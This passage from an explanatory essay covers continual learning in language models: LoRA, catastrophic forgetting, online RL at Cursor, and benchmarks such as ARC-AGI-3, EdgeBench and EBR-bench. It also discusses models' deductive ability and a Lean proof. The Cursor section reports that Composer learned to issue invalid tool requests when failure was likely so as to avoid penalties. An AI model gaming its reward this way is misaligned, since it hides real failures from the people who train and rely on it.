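Fine-tuning repeats the training step described earlier on new material, such as the log of last week's repair. Developers often use a cheaper version called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them:

new weights = W + B × A

Here W is one of the model's large tables of weights, with perhaps 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million numbers. B might have 4,096 rows and 8 columns, while A might have 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together, B and A contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as W.

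Training on a single document can have very little effect. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a model with 7 billion weights on short passages and then asked it questions about them without showing it the text. Training directly on a passage raised accuracy only from 32.7% to 33.5%.

Their system, SEAL, has the model write its own training material. The model lists implications of the passage, which for the shop might include "the order service reads its password when it starts" and "a rejected login soon after a password change suggests an old password". A training program then uses the list to update the weights, and a test checks how well the updated model answers questions. SEAL rewards lists that lead to better answers, so the model gets better at writing them. Accuracy rose to 39.7% with lists the model wrote before this reward training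 and to 47.0% with lists it wrote afterwards. The second figure is slightly above the 46.3% reached with lists written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model.

SEAL needs ready-made questions about each passage, and a repair log doesn't come with them. Testing one list took 30 to 45 seconds because the system had to retrain the model each time. When Zweiger and colleagues had the model learn one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined.

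### Why learning one task can erase another

In severe cases this decline is called catastrophic forgetting. Researchers first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, and it still affects large language models. The cause is easiest to see in a model that multiplies its input by a single weight, w.

Suppose the model has two jobs, refunds and outages. For refunds, the input is 1 and the right output is 2, so w should be 2. For outages, the input is 2 and the right output is also 2, so w should be 1. The penalty is the square of the error. The model already handles refunds perfectly, and we now train it only on outages, with a step size of 0.1.

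| | w | Penalty on refunds | Penalty on outages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on outages | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| After one step | 1.2 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| After two steps | 1.04 | 0.92 | 0.006 |

The training step follows the slope of the outage penalty, which contains no information about refunds.

A model can lose one job while training on another even when it has enough weights to do both. No single value of w does both jobs perfectly, so suppose we add a second weight, v, making the output w × input + v. With w = 0 and v = 2, the model gets both jobs right. But if we start from w = 2 and v = 0 and train only on outages, we end up at w = 1.2 and v = −0.4. The model then handles outages perfectly, but its output for refunds is 0.8 instead of 2.

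If we mix refund examples into the training, it does find w = 0 and v = 2. This remedy, called replay, requires keeping old examples and paying to train on them again. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) presents a service that stores an agent's past attempts and reuses them to train the model while the agent keeps working. On one adversarial task, this training led to less forgetting than in-context learning and transferred better to later scenarios. One task is too few to show that the method would work for an ordinary shop.

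### Why providers keep the weights fixed

Even if further training caused no forgetting, providers would have good reasons not to keep training a released model. One copy of the weights can serve many customers at once, which spreads the cost of the hardware. A private copy of a trillion-weight model would take about a terabyte at one byte per weight. LoRA corrections are far smaller, but the provider would still have to train, store and check one for every customer.

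Updating the shared copy instead would raise privacy problems. The shop's log might contain the new password, and a model trained on the log might repeat the password to a stranger. The shop can delete a note, but nobody has a reliable way to remove a single fact from a model's weights. A malicious customer could also try to teach the shared model something harmful.

Testing may be the largest obstacle. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of learning after release is "loss of certification" rather than computing time. A released model has benchmark reports, safety reviews, compatibility tests and sometimes outside approval, all of which apply to one set of weights. If the weights change overnight, the shop's engineer can no longer assume that yesterday's tests describe today's model.

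### Attempts to let the weights keep learning

One approach is to let different parts of a network learn at different speeds. An ordinary language model has only two speeds. Attention responds to every new word, while the blocks that hold much of the model's long-term knowledge never change after training. Behrouz and colleagues add blocks that update at speeds in between, and the blocks that update less often retain what they have learned for longer.

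They built this into Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion weights, in a design called Hope, and trained the models on a further 15 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). In three tests, the models had to sort short texts, such as questions to a bank, into categories that arrived in stages. Hope beat in-context learning and an older method that protects the weights most important to earlier tasks. Sorting texts is very different from repairing servers, though. On a test of finding several facts in a text of 16,000 tokens, a version of Hope that replaced standard attention scored only 14.8%, while an ordinary model scored 61.4% and a version of Hope that kept attention scored 60.8%. The new memory therefore works better as an addition to attention than as a substitute.

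Another approach, used in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), is to train the model in small steps as it reads a long text, which compresses the text into its weights. Earlier training prepares the starting weights to learn well this way. With 3 billion weights, the model gained as much from longer texts as a model with full attention, and it was 2.7 times faster at 128,000 tokens because it didn't have to compare each new token with every earlier one. This is a promising replacement for a very long context window, but what the model learned would help the shop next week only if someone saved the changed weights, and that would bring back the problems of forgetting and testing.

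Sparse memory updates are meant to add new knowledge without overwriting the old. The model has a large table of memory slots and uses only a few of them for any given word. When it learns a fact, training changes only the slots that the model uses much more for that fact than for ordinary text. Jessy Lin and colleagues tested this in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). After the model learned new facts, its score on older general-knowledge questions fell by 11% with sparse updates, 71% with LoRA and 89% with ordinary fine-tuning. This is clear evidence that forgetting depends heavily on which parameters are changed.

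Self-distillation trains into a model's weights what it learns from its context. The model answers with a worked example in its context window, and training then adjusts the weights until it gives nearly the same probabilities without the example. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested a variant that also kept the model close to its previous version as it learned each new task, and compared it with seven other methods on one model with 8 billion weights.

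The model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about company finances, and then about biology, with 500 examples of each. Self-distillation was the only method that finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. One method repeatedly rewrote the model's instructions instead of changing its weights. Its finance score rose by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. So rewriting instructions can also cause something like catastrophic forgetting, although the shop could avoid this by saving the finance instructions and loading them when needed.

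A method that preserves old knowledge may also preserve facts that are no longer true. The shop's model, for example, would need to forget the old password's location but retain its knowledge of databases. In another test, the model had to learn facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia, and self-distillation did poorly at replacing the outdated ones. Reinforcement learning did best, but was sensitive to errors in the rewards.

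### What companies actually use

The best-documented products whose weights change with use come from Cursor, the company behind the code editor of that name. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and learns from whether the programmer accepts it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

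0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so it pays to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needs only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data for the next training step. A model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Cursor does something similar with Composer, its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that turns users' reactions during real work into rewards, adjusts all the weights, tests the new version and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours. The gains were modest. In a comparison between users of the old and new versions, the new agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and its users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied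 replies.

The same account shows why someone has to watch such a system. Cursor originally threw out examples in which Composer's request to a tool was invalid. Composer learned to make invalid requests when it was likely to fail, because this avoided the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

So B1 is not true of every product, even if we look only at weights. But each version of Composer stays fixed until the next one replaces it. Each update also combines feedback from many users, so the shop's odd arrangement with its invoicing program would barely affect the weights. Cursor is exploring versions for particular organizations, and a start-up called Engram wants to put a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights, according to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*.

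Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain write that most other providers give users a new model only every few months. Between releases, those providers' customers have to rely on memory outside the weights, such as Astra's notes in Codex.

### Sutton and Javed's case for changing the weights

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". In his cure, each weight gets its own step size, which the system also learns. Most of these step sizes are tiny, so a new example disturbs little of what the network has learned. The cure also uses continual backpropagation, which is ordinary training that keeps adding new units with random weights for the network to learn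 with.

The example of refunds and outages shows why both parts are useful. Separate step sizes alone would not keep the refund output correct, because training on outages pushes both w and v down, and a fall in either makes the refund output too low. Suppose the network also has a unit that outputs 0 when the input is 1 and 1 when the input is 2. If w and v stay at 2 and 0 and the new unit learns a weight of −2, the output for outages is 4 − 2 = 2, and the output for refunds does not change. In a real network, the system would have to find useful units by trial and error.

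The published evidence for continual backpropagation concerns loss of plasticity, which the paper explicitly distinguishes from catastrophic forgetting. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), by Dohare, Hernandez Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton, showed that ordinary networks gradually lose the ability to learn anything new, and that continual backpropagation preserved this ability by resetting a small fraction of little-used units. Sutton's claim of a cure therefore also depends on the separate step sizes working in very large networks, and he hopes to combine the two methods in the next couple of years. Javed adds that developers would have to train a new model from scratch rather than apply the methods to an existing one, so even if he and Sutton are right, today's released models would stay as they are.

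Sutton and Javed also argue that a frozen model cannot keep up with a changing world. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is vastly more complex than any mind in it, so whatever a model knows is a rough approximation that it must keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. *Position* (2026) argues that training a system and then freezing it only postpones the need to learn. When the interviewers mentioned Cursor, Javed accepted its Tab and Composer as examples of continual learning, but called them inefficient because anyone who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with everyone else's data.

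The hypothesis is a strong argument that the whole system must keep adapting, but a weaker one that the weights must do all the adapting. The shop can write down a fact such as a new password location. Javed's example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are makes a better case for changing the weights. They can't walk at first, but learn to over two or three years by watching their feet. It is hard to see how a written note could replace that practice. Debugging may also take some practice of this kind, since an experienced engineer often senses which of a hundred alerts matters without being able to say why.

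### Could notes and a long window be enough?

Brockman's remarks at Astra's launch suggest that OpenAI's leadership doesn't think it matters much where the memory is stored. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) go further and argue that feedback from ordinary work is enough for continual learning if an external memory turns each job into rules that a fixed model can look up. They report improvement with two models. They work for a company that sells such memory, while Sutton and Javed are building a company around the opposite view.

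The case for notes has become stronger as models have become better at using long texts. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 96.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8% on a test of finding the right item among eight similar ones in texts of roughly half a million to a million tokens. A window that size could hold a great many of the shop's repair notes. But finding a passage is easier than changing one's approach because of it, and each time the model uses the notes, the provider has to either process them again or have stored the results of processing them earlier.

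*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* concludes that methods based on prompts alone are insufficient in most of the situations it tested. But when an agent worked in an application that its own earlier actions had changed, a growing playbook of written advice beat the unaided model at every task length, as did fine-tuning. The comparison used only a small model. A stronger one may write better advice and follow it more reliably, so the negative result may not apply to Astra.

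For a second password failure, a good note is probably better than new weights. The shop can read it, correct it the same day and delete it when the system changes. Changing the weights makes more sense when the model has handled a thousand different failures and the useful lesson is a sense of where to look first that nobody has managed to put into words.

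## Do models get better at an unfamiliar task with practice?

A system with notes can learn without changing its weights. How much it learns in practice depends on how long the learning has to last. Within an episode, the shop's agent might use what it reads in a log at 2:05 a.m. to choose its command at 2:06. Between episodes, it might use Monday's repair during a similar outage on Friday. Across different kinds of tasks, it might get better at sorting out disputed invoices after a month of repairing servers. An agent can learn well within an episode and carry nothing into the next. Some results from 2026 that seem to conflict come from tests that measured learning over different spans.

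### Working out the rules of a game

ARC-AGI-3 tests learning within an episode. It has 135 small, hand-designed, turn-based games played on a grid. The player isn't told the controls, the rules or the goal. In one game, the player has to discover that one action rotates a container, another dips it in paint, and the goal is to reproduce a pattern shown in the corner. Later levels of a game build on what the player had to learn in earlier ones.

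Before the launch, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. A model loses credit on a level if it takes more actions than the median for the people who completed it. In a forum post, *momom2's shortform*, momom2 complains that this penalty is quadratic and that harder levels count for more. Under a quadratic penalty, a model that takes twice as many actions as the median gets a quarter of the credit, and a model that finishes every level but takes three times as many scores about 11%.

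A score of 100% is also much better than an ordinary person's. ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve all the games means that at least two people solved each one. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, and momom2's rough estimate is 40–80%.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in spring 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, according to Buntz (2026), in *Research & Development World*. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays and reasoning records to find out why. The models often noticed what an action did but drew the wrong conclusion from it. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 cleared the first level in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The level was forgiving enough to clear despite this false belief. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, but Opus kept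 clicking the targets and never recovered. An agent in the shop would make a similar mistake if it restarted a service, saw orders return, and concluded that restarting fixes rejected passwords.

The scores then rose very quickly:

| 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Standard |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Standard |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
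| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | OpenAI's adapter |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | Not named |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100% | Not named |

The November figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per model but not the harness used. Its 99.95% score for GPT-6 matches Astra's score with the adapter, so the November scores probably come from runs with adapters too.

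Several smaller models released in the autumn scored below 6% on the games. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55%, although it had scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, an older set of puzzles that require no exploration. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored about the same on those puzzles, 83.9%, but 72.44% on the games. It seems that a model can be good at finding a rule in examples it is given and very bad at discovering one by trying things, though these two models may also have used different harnesses.

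### Why the adapter made such a difference

The standard harness carries forward the notes a model chooses to keep, while OpenAI's adapter preserves the model's private reasoning and uses compaction. The same two changes had nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games in OpenAI's July test. With them, Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness. It also needed about a sixth as much output across the public games.

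Astra's results at different settings suggest that memory mattered more than the amount of thinking. It scored 96.7% with reasoning off and the adapter on, compared with 62.7% with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. There should be little private reasoning to preserve when reasoning is off, so most of the benefit at that setting presumably came from a better record of the game. In the standard harness, Astra did twice as well with reasoning off (35.2%) as with a little reasoning (17.5%), perhaps because it put more of its thinking into visible notes, which that harness let it keep.

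When OpenAI published its July scores, ARC Prize replied that official results use one standard setup, without provider-specific settings, so that comparisons are fair (The Decoder). It now reports both scores, but still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness. The adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with a person, because someone playing a game remembers what they were thinking a minute ago. The standard harness tests something closer to learning between episodes, since the model has to write down what will be useful later.

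With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than models even after models learned to finish the games. The baseline is fairly demanding, because it leaves out everyone who failed the level. But ARC Prize paid its testers for their time and for each game they completed, so they had no financial reason to save actions, and some may have clicked around freely.

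Even so, this is strong evidence that Astra can learn the rules of a small, unfamiliar world from very little experience. It counts against the strongest form of B5, the claim that models succeed only at what they have practised, although we can't tell from the score how many similar games Astra played in training. ARC Prize still doesn't call the model AGI, because the games are much simpler than most work. In the official runs, Astra also starts each game without any information from the others, so a perfect score is compatible with B1, the premise that a released model learns nothing lasting.

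### Is a rising score evidence of learning?

An agent that works on one job all day has far more to learn than a player of these games. *EdgeBench* (2026), from the Seed research group at ByteDance, sets 134 tasks, including scientific data analysis, large software changes and machine-checked proofs. Human experts spent an average of 57 hours on each task, and agents get at least 12. Agents can test their work whenever they like and submit it to a hidden judge, which returns a score or a diagnosis.

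Over roughly 38,000 hours of work by five models, the average of the best scores so far followed a regular curve:

S(t) = S_max ÷ (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

Here t is the time spent, S_max is the score the curve levels off towards, t_mid is the time it takes to get halfway there, and β sets how steep the rise is. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, averaged 39.0 points out of 100 after two hours, 45.7 after four and 51.3 after twelve. The curve explained 99.8% of the variation, but three other S-shaped formulas fitted almost as well, and averaging over 134 tasks smooths out the plateaus and sudden jumps of individual runs. The curve is useful for forecasting, since fitting it to the first six and a half hours predicted the average over the rest of the day to within a point, but it doesn't explain why the scores rise.

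Best-so-far scores would rise even if the agents learned nothing, because they can never fall. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of solving a problem in any given hour and starts over each hour. Its chance of having solved the problem is 10% after one hour and 72% after twelve.

*EdgeBench* tests this explanation by giving Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks, either in one continuous run that kept its files and feedback or in six separate two-hour attempts, with no memory between them and only the best result kept. Continuous work scored 43.0 and the separate attempts 36.1, so repeated luck does not explain the whole rise. But the restarts also threw away unfinished work. An agent halfway through a program that takes three hours to write benefits from keeping it, even if it has learned nothing from writing it, so the 6.9-point difference combines the effect of learning with the effect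 of keeping unfinished work.

One of the runs shows what this learning looks like. A GPT-5.5 agent had to reconstruct the published analysis of a gravitational-wave signal. Only 27 of its 224 submissions improved its best score by at least a tenth of a point. But the judge's feedback showed that the agent was losing the most points on one component, the motion of the objects that had produced the wave. The agent concentrated on that component and raised its score from 64.2 to 89.0 within an hour and 17 submissions. It was still searching, but it used what it had learned to decide where to search, much as an engineer might during an outage.

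The claim that learning speed doubles about every three months comes from 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts scored about the same, roughly 7 points out of 100. Learning speed here means points gained over two hours, and it rose about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex, in September 2025, and GPT-5.5, in April 2026. A larger share of newer models' submissions also improved on their previous best, so they weren't just trying more often. But models with equally poor first attempts can differ in how much they already know, and a better programmer will improve a bad first draft faster even without learning anything new. The doubling is therefore good evidence that models are getting better at improving their own work, but weaker evidence about how quickly they learn.

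### Playing the same board game again and again

Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests whether one attempt at a task helps with the next. Agents repeatedly play *Earthborne Rangers*, a card-based board game about exploring a wilderness, in which a player can achieve up to 21 objectives. Epoch chose the game because it is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorized it, and it requires long-term planning but very little spatial reasoning. Experienced players take two to four hours to play the part that the test covers. The agents get the rulebook, a card database and a map. Epoch encourages them to take notes and tells them that only their last few playthroughs count, so they can experiment in the earlier ones.

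Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) found no improvement over 30 playthroughs. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed far below the 20 objectives an experienced player achieved. They outscored older models from the start, so the progress over the previous year came from training rather than practice.

Part of the trouble was fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck. The day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards to fatigue per round and gets about 15 rounds a day. Random play loses 3.5 cards per round and lasts about five rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each lost 2.1 cards per round and got fewer than eight rounds, because they chased objectives without first dealing with threats. The agents also tried few kinds of deck, even though the strongest decks might score twice as much as the weakest and the agents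 could use most of the playthroughs to experiment.

Epoch then gave the agents a strategy guide containing all the advice one experienced player could think of. They achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, which suggested that they couldn't make good use of advice even when someone else had written it. Epoch later replaced the guide with one that recommends a specific deck and gives step-by-step instructions, which helped more. The agents could therefore follow a good plan much better than the first result implied. But the new guide nearly gives them the answers, and following it is a different skill from using the mistakes of ten games to work out a plan.

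GPT-6 Astra raised scores sharply in September. It got a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to the summary of Epoch's October update in *Benjamin Ou*, Epoch AI's profile page for one of the benchmark's researchers. Earlier models had used the card without exploiting its full power. The best human tester had found the same trick, so it was legitimate play, and an employer would be pleased with an agent that found such a shortcut. But the card let the player avoid much of the planning that Epoch wanted to measure, so Epoch banned it. We also can't tell from the perfect scores whether Astra found the trick through practice or by reading the card list more cleverly.

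Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, which covers developments up to October, describes a better way to isolate the effect of practice:

learning score = best of the last two playthroughs in a run of ten − best of two playthroughs in a run of only two

Both halves of the comparison use the best of two attempts, so the practised agent gets no extra chances to be lucky. In July, the learning scores were either negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one experimental setting, and other leading models had gained two or three. Epoch attributes the change to better notes. Since Astra's release, Epoch has also seen leading models do better on average than the median human tester, and occasionally as well as the best one. The July report's title is therefore out of date, though it was correct about the models of the time.

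The gains are still modest and depend on the settings. Before the card ban, summarizing GPT-5.5's history earlier raised its score by 13.3 percentage points, or nearly three objectives, about as much as most of the newer models gained from eight games of practice. Extending runs from ten playthroughs to 18 added little. Generality Labs, which audited the test in July, thought that the test's note-taking setup kept the models from showing all they could learn. It also found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes. Epoch declined to make the agents tidy their notes regularly because it wants to know whether they will do so unprompted. That choice is sensible for testing how models behave by default, but the scores probably understate what these models could achieve.

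### From one job to the next

Outages rarely repeat exactly, so *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) uses sequences of different problems with something hidden in common. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews. The tables have cryptic names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. An agent that remembers this can answer later questions with fewer queries. Halfway through, the tables get new names and formats, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

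The main measure compares an agent that keeps its experience with the same agent starting fresh on every problem:

gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

If an agent scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 0.15 ÷ 0.60, or 25%. The highest gain was 25.4%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context window. Agents learned well in some sequences, such as one about forecasting sales, and hardly at all in others, such as poker. They often stuck with early mistakes even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

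The 25% figure probably understates how much of the learnable material the agents learned. In one sequence, the agent reports which radio channels are in use. Asawa and colleagues score it from the start against a full list, which includes channels that hardly transmit until later. Even a perfect learner could not name those channels before there was any sign of them.

The form of memory affects how much the model gains. In another system built on Sonnet 4.6, the gain fell to 18.2% when the model kept a notepad instead of its full history.

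But keeping everything in context doesn't work indefinitely. In *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026), agents worked through up to 40 ordinary software problems or 20 office-assistant tasks in a single session. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well as when they started each task fresh, while DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 5.9 percentage points on average. When a larger context window let the software sessions keep up to 900,000 tokens of raw history, all three did worse, and DeepSeek lost 15.1 points. In *EdgeBench*, by contrast, a million-token window helped Opus 4.8. One likely reason is that old text from the same job is still relevant, while much of the text from 39 finished jobs is a distraction.

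Froger and colleagues also found that with experience, agents produced 20–60% less output, inspected fewer files and reused scripts they had written for earlier tasks. But they reused mistakes too. One agent's script for fetching a user's contacts stopped after 130 records, and later tasks that reused the script had the same limit. Agents succeeded in 77.2% of runs that used scripts with a fixed limit like this, compared with 86.7% of runs that used scripts that checked whether they had retrieved everything. The comparison isn't randomized, so harder tasks may explain some of the difference. Still, a saved repair script in the shop could easily fail in the same way.

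So far, practice has helped agents work faster more than it has improved their final results. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, gave five agents sequences of related machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. A quarter of the way through the time limit, agents that remembered earlier problems led agents that didn't by 24 points out of 100 on average. By the deadline, the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points.

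Much of the early lead may have come from reaching a working solution sooner. Qin and colleagues' efficiency measure averages the best score so far over the whole period, counting it as zero until the agent has a working solution. With experience, the model Kimi K3 reached that point 9.2 minutes sooner. If its first working solution scored 70, the time saved would by itself add about 21 points, as much as Kimi K3 gained in total. Saving nine minutes matters when customers can't place orders, but this looks more like remembering how to set up the job than becoming a better researcher.

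*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) uses longer professional assignments, arranged in 120 ladders of five levels each. An agent must pass each level to reach the next, and later levels build on earlier work. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, cleared 47.7% of all levels and finished 23.3% of the ladders. These scores don't show whether the system learned. A system that learned nothing and had a 75% chance of passing each level it reached would clear about 46% of levels and finish 24% of ladders, but the results are equally compatible with a system that learns while the levels get harder. Distinguishing the two would require comparing agents that keep their experience with agents that don't, as Asawa and colleagues do.

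### From one kind of work to another

There is much less evidence that practice helps when the next task has little in common with the last. Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCL*, tested agents on sequences of coding, research and language problems. They compared sequences designed so that parts of earlier solutions would be useful later with sequences that left this to chance. When overlap wasn't guaranteed, memory often helped only a little and sometimes made the agents worse. We would expect this if agents mostly reuse particular facts and procedures. A note about where the shop keeps its passwords doesn't help with a disputed invoice, and an agent that tries to apply it there will waste time or make a mistake.

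People also gain more general habits from a job, such as checking an assumption before relying on it. Qin and colleagues looked for something similar in agents by giving them insights that matched their task, shuffled insights, or no insights. The matching insights changed how the agents started and what they tried, but did not consistently improve their final results.

Training can reduce how much worse a model does in a long session. Froger and colleagues trained a model with 30 billion weights on office-assistant tasks, either one at a time or in long sessions where earlier work remained in view. They then tested both versions on sequences of software problems, which were not part of this training. The version trained on separate tasks did 21.9 percentage points worse in a long session than when it started each problem fresh. The version trained in long sessions did only 6.0 points worse,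 and it ran more than twice as many tests of its work per problem. It evidently applied what it had learned about handling its own past work on office tasks to code.

That is real transfer from one kind of work to another, but it happened while the developers were changing the model's weights. It also complicates the second colleague's position, because learning from experience appears to be partly a skill that companies can train into a model before release, just as they train it to debug. If an agent handles the shop's outages better every week, that might be because its developers trained it to improve with practice.

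## Can current models deduce?

The second colleague's premise B3, that current models cannot truly deduce, could refer to three different failures in the shop.

Suppose the model knows that every service that restarted after 2 a.m. has the new password, and that the order service does not have it. If the model concludes that the order service restarted after 2 a.m., it has failed to make a valid inference. Now suppose a developer fine-tunes the model on the shop's manual, where one page says that the order service logs in as "kestrel" and another says that the finance team owns the kestrel account. If the model can repeat both facts but can't say which team owns the order service's account, it has failed to combine what it learned in training. Finally, if the outage has a cause that nobody has written about, a model that can only recombine what people have written might reason without error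 and still never think of that cause.

### Following valid steps

Whether an argument is valid depends on its form, so a model that applies the form correctly should do equally well when the names and numbers change. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), a paper by researchers at Apple, tested this by turning 100 school mathematics problems from a popular benchmark into templates and generating 50 versions of each. Most models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, although the strongest lost little. Accuracy fell further, by up to 65%, when an irrelevant remark was added to the problems. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis over three days, and five of them are smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total.

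These results show that the models of 2024 relied partly on familiar wording, but not that they couldn't reason at all. A pupil might also subtract the kiwis, assuming that teachers only mention details that matter.

In June 2025, another Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested models trained to reason at length before answering, using puzzles that can be made harder step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves. The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero as the puzzles grew. Giving them the algorithm, so that they only had to carry it out, made no meaningful difference.

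*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argued that the test had measured how much text the models could output. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with fifteen disks takes 32,767 moves. Even at five tokens a move, the list would take more than 160,000 tokens, beyond those models' output limits. When the prompt asked for a short program that prints the moves, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and other models usually got it right in under 5,000 tokens. But the program is a textbook exercise, so the models may have memorized it.

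Small error rates also compound over long solutions. If a model makes each move correctly with probability r, its chance of getting all n moves right is rⁿ. With r at 99.9%, it would solve 88% of seven-disk puzzles, 36% of ten-disk puzzles and fewer than 2% of twelve-disk puzzles. A graph of those results would look like a sudden collapse, even though the model is equally reliable at every move.

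That can't be the whole explanation. In response to critics, *The Illusion of Thinking* added a test with a less familiar puzzle, Checker Jumping, which needs fewer moves than the Tower of Hanoi. The models failed at smaller sizes, and giving them the algorithm again didn't help. The comment argues that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, because each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, while other puzzles require a search among many possible moves. This explains why a puzzle with a shorter solution can be harder, but not why a model that has the algorithm still fails.

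The River Crossing results were weaker evidence, because some of the larger puzzles had no solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated the test using only solvable puzzles, and models solved some with more than 100 pairs of travellers. But they still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could work in stages. So the original paper found a real weakness in the models of early 2025 but exaggerated it.

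*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) collects many more examples. Models have changed their answers when researchers reordered the premises of an argument or the options in a multiple-choice question. They have done worse at coding tasks after someone renamed the variables, and have made mistakes in syllogisms, counting and long multiplication. The survey is useful for deciding where to look for errors. But because it is a collection of failures, mostly from studies of models several generations older than GPT-6 Astra, we can't use it to estimate how often a current model makes them.

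Newer puzzle results are much better. Astra got a near-perfect score on ARC Prize's games when it used the adapter that preserved its reasoning, and the games required it to work out rules and then apply them over many moves. But the best recent evidence about whether each step of a model's reasoning is valid comes from mathematics, where a program can check every step.

### How Lean checks a proof

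Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. In Lean, a proof of "if P, then Q" is a procedure that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. The deduction about the shop's restart looks like this:

```
theorem not_restarted
    (rule : ∀ s, Restarted s → HasNew s)
    (fact : ¬ HasNew order) :
    ¬ Restarted order :=
  fun h => fact (rule order h)
```

The second line is the premise that every service `s` that restarted has the new password. The third is the premise that the order service doesn't have it, and the fourth is the conclusion. The last line is the proof. It assumes, as `h`, that the order service restarted. Applying the rule to `h` shows that the order service has the new password, which contradicts the other premise, so the assumption must be false. Lean would reject the proof if it used `rule invoices h` instead, because `h` is about the order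 service, not the invoicing program.

Lean can't check whether the premises are true of the shop. If a service restarted but failed to load the new password, the rule is false, and the proof is no help in understanding the outage. Someone also has to check separately that a formal statement means what its author intended, because Lean can't.

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. Written proofs skip steps that experts find obvious, but Lean requires every step, and the agents' proof has 13 million lines and about 29,500 intermediate theorems. Anthropic reports that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and that a separate program confirmed that it proves the right statement.

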